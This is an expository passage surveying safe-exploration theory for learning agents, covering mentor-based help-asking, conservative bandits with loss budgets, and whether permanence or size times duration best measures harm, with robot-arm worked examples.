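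An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be as useless as a parked car. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025, published in a journal in 2026), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues add reward to their earlier setting and let each action change which situations come next. There are still no resets, and the agent starts with no knowledge of the environment. They prove that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier setting also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor in this one. Roughly, this is because the guarantee has to hold whatever the danger turns out to be, so the agent can seldom risk departing from what the mentor would do. Copying the mentor that closely also earns the agent similar rewards.

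| Work | Setting | What the helper must be like | Regret | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, Mentee | Any computable environment | Worth imitating | None against the mentor in the long run | Probability falls to zero |
| Kosoy | Finite states, actions and hypotheses | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | H^(3/4) against the best policy | H^(1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, safety only | Infinitely many situations | Safe, with a learnable policy | T^(−1/(2n+1)) against the mentor | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
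| Plaut and colleagues, safety and reward | Infinitely many states, irreversible actions | Safe and competent, with a learnable policy | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) against the mentor | A shrinking share of steps |

All four results depend on the helper. Kosoy's agent can end up far better than its advisor, but only if the advisor never enters a trap, and few human experts could promise that. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as that mentor. They suggest that if nobody can supply an almost perfectly safe mentor for some high-stakes use, it may be better not to use AI there.

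*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Cohen, 2026) combines a mentor with deliberate pessimism. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designer makes the agent consider a hugely negative reward possible too. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has much to lose, so it avoids untested schemes that might plausibly lead to the huge loss. In the earlier theorem, by contrast, the agent keeps exploring in the hope of something better until it meets with disaster. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value drops below a threshold, and Cohen proves that the agent's regret against its best mentor is sublinear.

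### A huge loss without a trap

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask for help. At each step it can abstain, which always earns 0 and teaches it nothing, or commit to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. They assume that committing earns a positive reward in a perfectly familiar situation and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If committing earns 1 in a familiar situation and the reward can fall by 2 per unit of distance from it, committing at a distance of 0.25 earns at least 0.5, but at a distance of 100 it could lose 199.

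The paper proves that caution is necessary because an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution doesn't help if every situation is far from familiar, because the agent can't safely find out whether committing would help. Between these extremes, the paper gives an algorithm that commits only in a trusted region around familiar situations and stops wherever the evidence shows harm. Its regret is sublinear if situations are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, though the bound gets much worse as the number of measurements grows.

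Liaw and Plaut's agent needs a safe way of doing nothing, which a drone in mid-air doesn't have. More importantly for irreversibility, their model contains no traps, so even after a terrible loss, the next step begins as if nothing had happened. They still call such a loss irreparable, because the agent can earn at most 1 per step and a large enough loss would take longer than its lifetime to win back. A loss can therefore be impossible to recover from because of its size alone, even if it doesn't trap the agent.

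### A budget for what learning may cost

Some operators can afford to lose a little while a system learns, and want to know how much exploration that buys. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study this in a *bandit problem*, where the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and its choices have no lasting effects. (Sutton and Barto's ten-action test was one.) Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. The company's current page is the *baseline*, and the learner must satisfy

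total reward up to step t ≥ (1 − α) × total baseline reward up to step t, for every t

With α = 0.1, the company can lose up to 10% of what the baseline would have earned. The learner's budget is the amount it has earned above the required minimum. If the baseline earns 0.5 per step, the minimum is 0.45, and each step with the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested page might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the learner has to use the baseline for nine steps before it can try a new page. If the new page turns out to earn 0.4, each further visit uses up 0.05. If it earns 0.6, each visit adds 0.15, and the learner can explore more freely.

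Wu and colleagues' algorithm lets upper-confidence-bound selection propose an option, then works out the lowest budget that could plausibly result. If that figure is negative, the learner takes the baseline instead. With K other options and a baseline reward of μ₀, the regret is at most of the order

√(K × T) + K / (α × μ₀)

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the price of the guarantee. For four other options, 10,000 steps and a baseline of 0.5, the terms are 200 and 80 when α is 0.1. If the company will risk only 1%, the second term rises to 800. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of about this size in the worst case.

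Wu and colleagues apply their main guarantee to expected rewards, so bad luck can still push the company below its minimum. Later work changes what the budget covers. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) describes a constraint on the rewards the learner actually receives. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), the expected reward must reach the minimum at every step, so the learner could never try the page that pays 0.4, however much the company had already earned. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to problems with states, where the comparison is harder to define because even the baseline's earnings over a short period can differ a good deal from its long-run average.

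A fixed cost limit leaves open how much worse off the operator can be for having let the system learn. A conservative learner bounds this loss, but only because it can always return to the baseline. Suppose one of the web pages were a trap, and the learner opened it after 900 steps with the baseline. The 45 units it had saved would cover losses of 0.45 per step for 100 steps, after which the company would fall below its minimum and stay there. Liaw and Plaut note that methods of this kind generally assume a bound on the harm from any one step and a known margin by which the baseline meets the constraint. The budget is therefore a way to manage only recoverable losses.

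### What permanence misses

These results give irreversibility a precise role in the theory of learning, but they don't settle whether irreversible harms are the ones safe exploration should prevent. Every movement of the robot arm permanently wears its joint bearings, so a literal ban on irreversible harm would stop the arm from moving.

Kosoy's definition of a trap is better because it concerns what the agent can still achieve, not whether the world has changed. An action leads into a trap if it lowers the best reward the agent can obtain in the very long run. Damaging a joint with one rough motion doesn't do that if a mechanic can replace the joint. The definition also permits good irreversible actions, such as welding two parts together, which Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition forbids.

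Defining a trap as an action that lowers the long-run average reward runs into a problem if every robot arm eventually breaks down for good, whatever its policy. The average is then zero after any action, so even crashing the arm on its first day doesn't count as entering a trap. A designer can fix this by choosing a finite horizon, such as ten years, but then a trap is a loss that lasts for most of that period, and permanence becomes a matter of degree.

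Permanence also depends on who is around to repair the damage. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state irreversible if the robot needs outside help to recover from it, as when an arm pushes an object off a table. The arm can't retrieve the object, but a person can pick it up in a few seconds. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and requests help only when necessary. The same fall would be much worse in an unstaffed warehouse, and no one could undo it if the object were a glass vase.

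If a robot arm breaks a worker's wrist, the worker may recover completely in six weeks, and the arm can go on placing parts for years, so it has entered no trap. Yet hardly anyone would let a robot break wrists in order to learn, even if every wrist were guaranteed to heal. The six weeks of pain can't be undone, but neither can an hour lost to slow work. If past time counts, every cost is irreversible, and irreversibility can't distinguish the harms that safe exploration should prevent from other costs of learning.

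### Size and permanence together

A natural repair is to combine the two. The loss from a single mistake is roughly

loss = size of the harm per day × days until recovery

The mistakes above add to regret in the same way. The wrong door adds 1 × 1 if the agent can leave and 1 × T if it can't, while Liaw and Plaut's terrible step adds a huge amount once. The table applies the formula to a robot arm with a working life of ten years. The figures are only illustrative, and the loss from a rough motion is the 0.05 used earlier for wear, spread over the ten years.

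| Harm | Size per day | Days | Loss | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rough motion | 0.000014 | 3,650 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Box knocked off the table | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | No |
| Worker's broken wrist | 200 | 42 | 8,400 | No |
| Arm wrecked, no replacement | 100 | 3,650 | 365,000 | Yes |

A rule against permanent harm forbids the rough motion, which does small but permanent harm, and allows the broken wrist, which is a large harm but heals. It should do the opposite. Limiting the rule to harm that is both large and permanent rightly allows the rough motion, but still allows the broken wrist. Extending it to harm that is either large or permanent forbids both. Multiplying size by duration ranks the harms much more sensibly, but someone still has to decide where on that scale harm becomes unacceptable, as they do on Aray's view.

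At these prices, though, 43 broken wrists cost less than one wrecked arm, so an owner who minimised the total cost would let the arm injure 43 workers rather than be wrecked. A separate limit on injuries would prevent that, whether or not the injuries heal.

Classifying harm by its size or permanence leaves out its probability. The UK regulator's tolerability bands take probability into account, and so do Plaut and colleagues, whose agent controls the chance of catastrophe.

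Whether a harm is permanent is more useful for deciding how an agent may learn about it than for deciding whether it matters. An arm can learn from knocking a box off the table, provided someone is there to pick the box up. If a movement might wreck the arm or kill someone, the arm has to learn this from a person, a model or a similar but safer situation, because it must not learn by making the mistake. The same applies to the broken wrist, although the wrist would heal, because a worker should not be injured so that the arm can learn.
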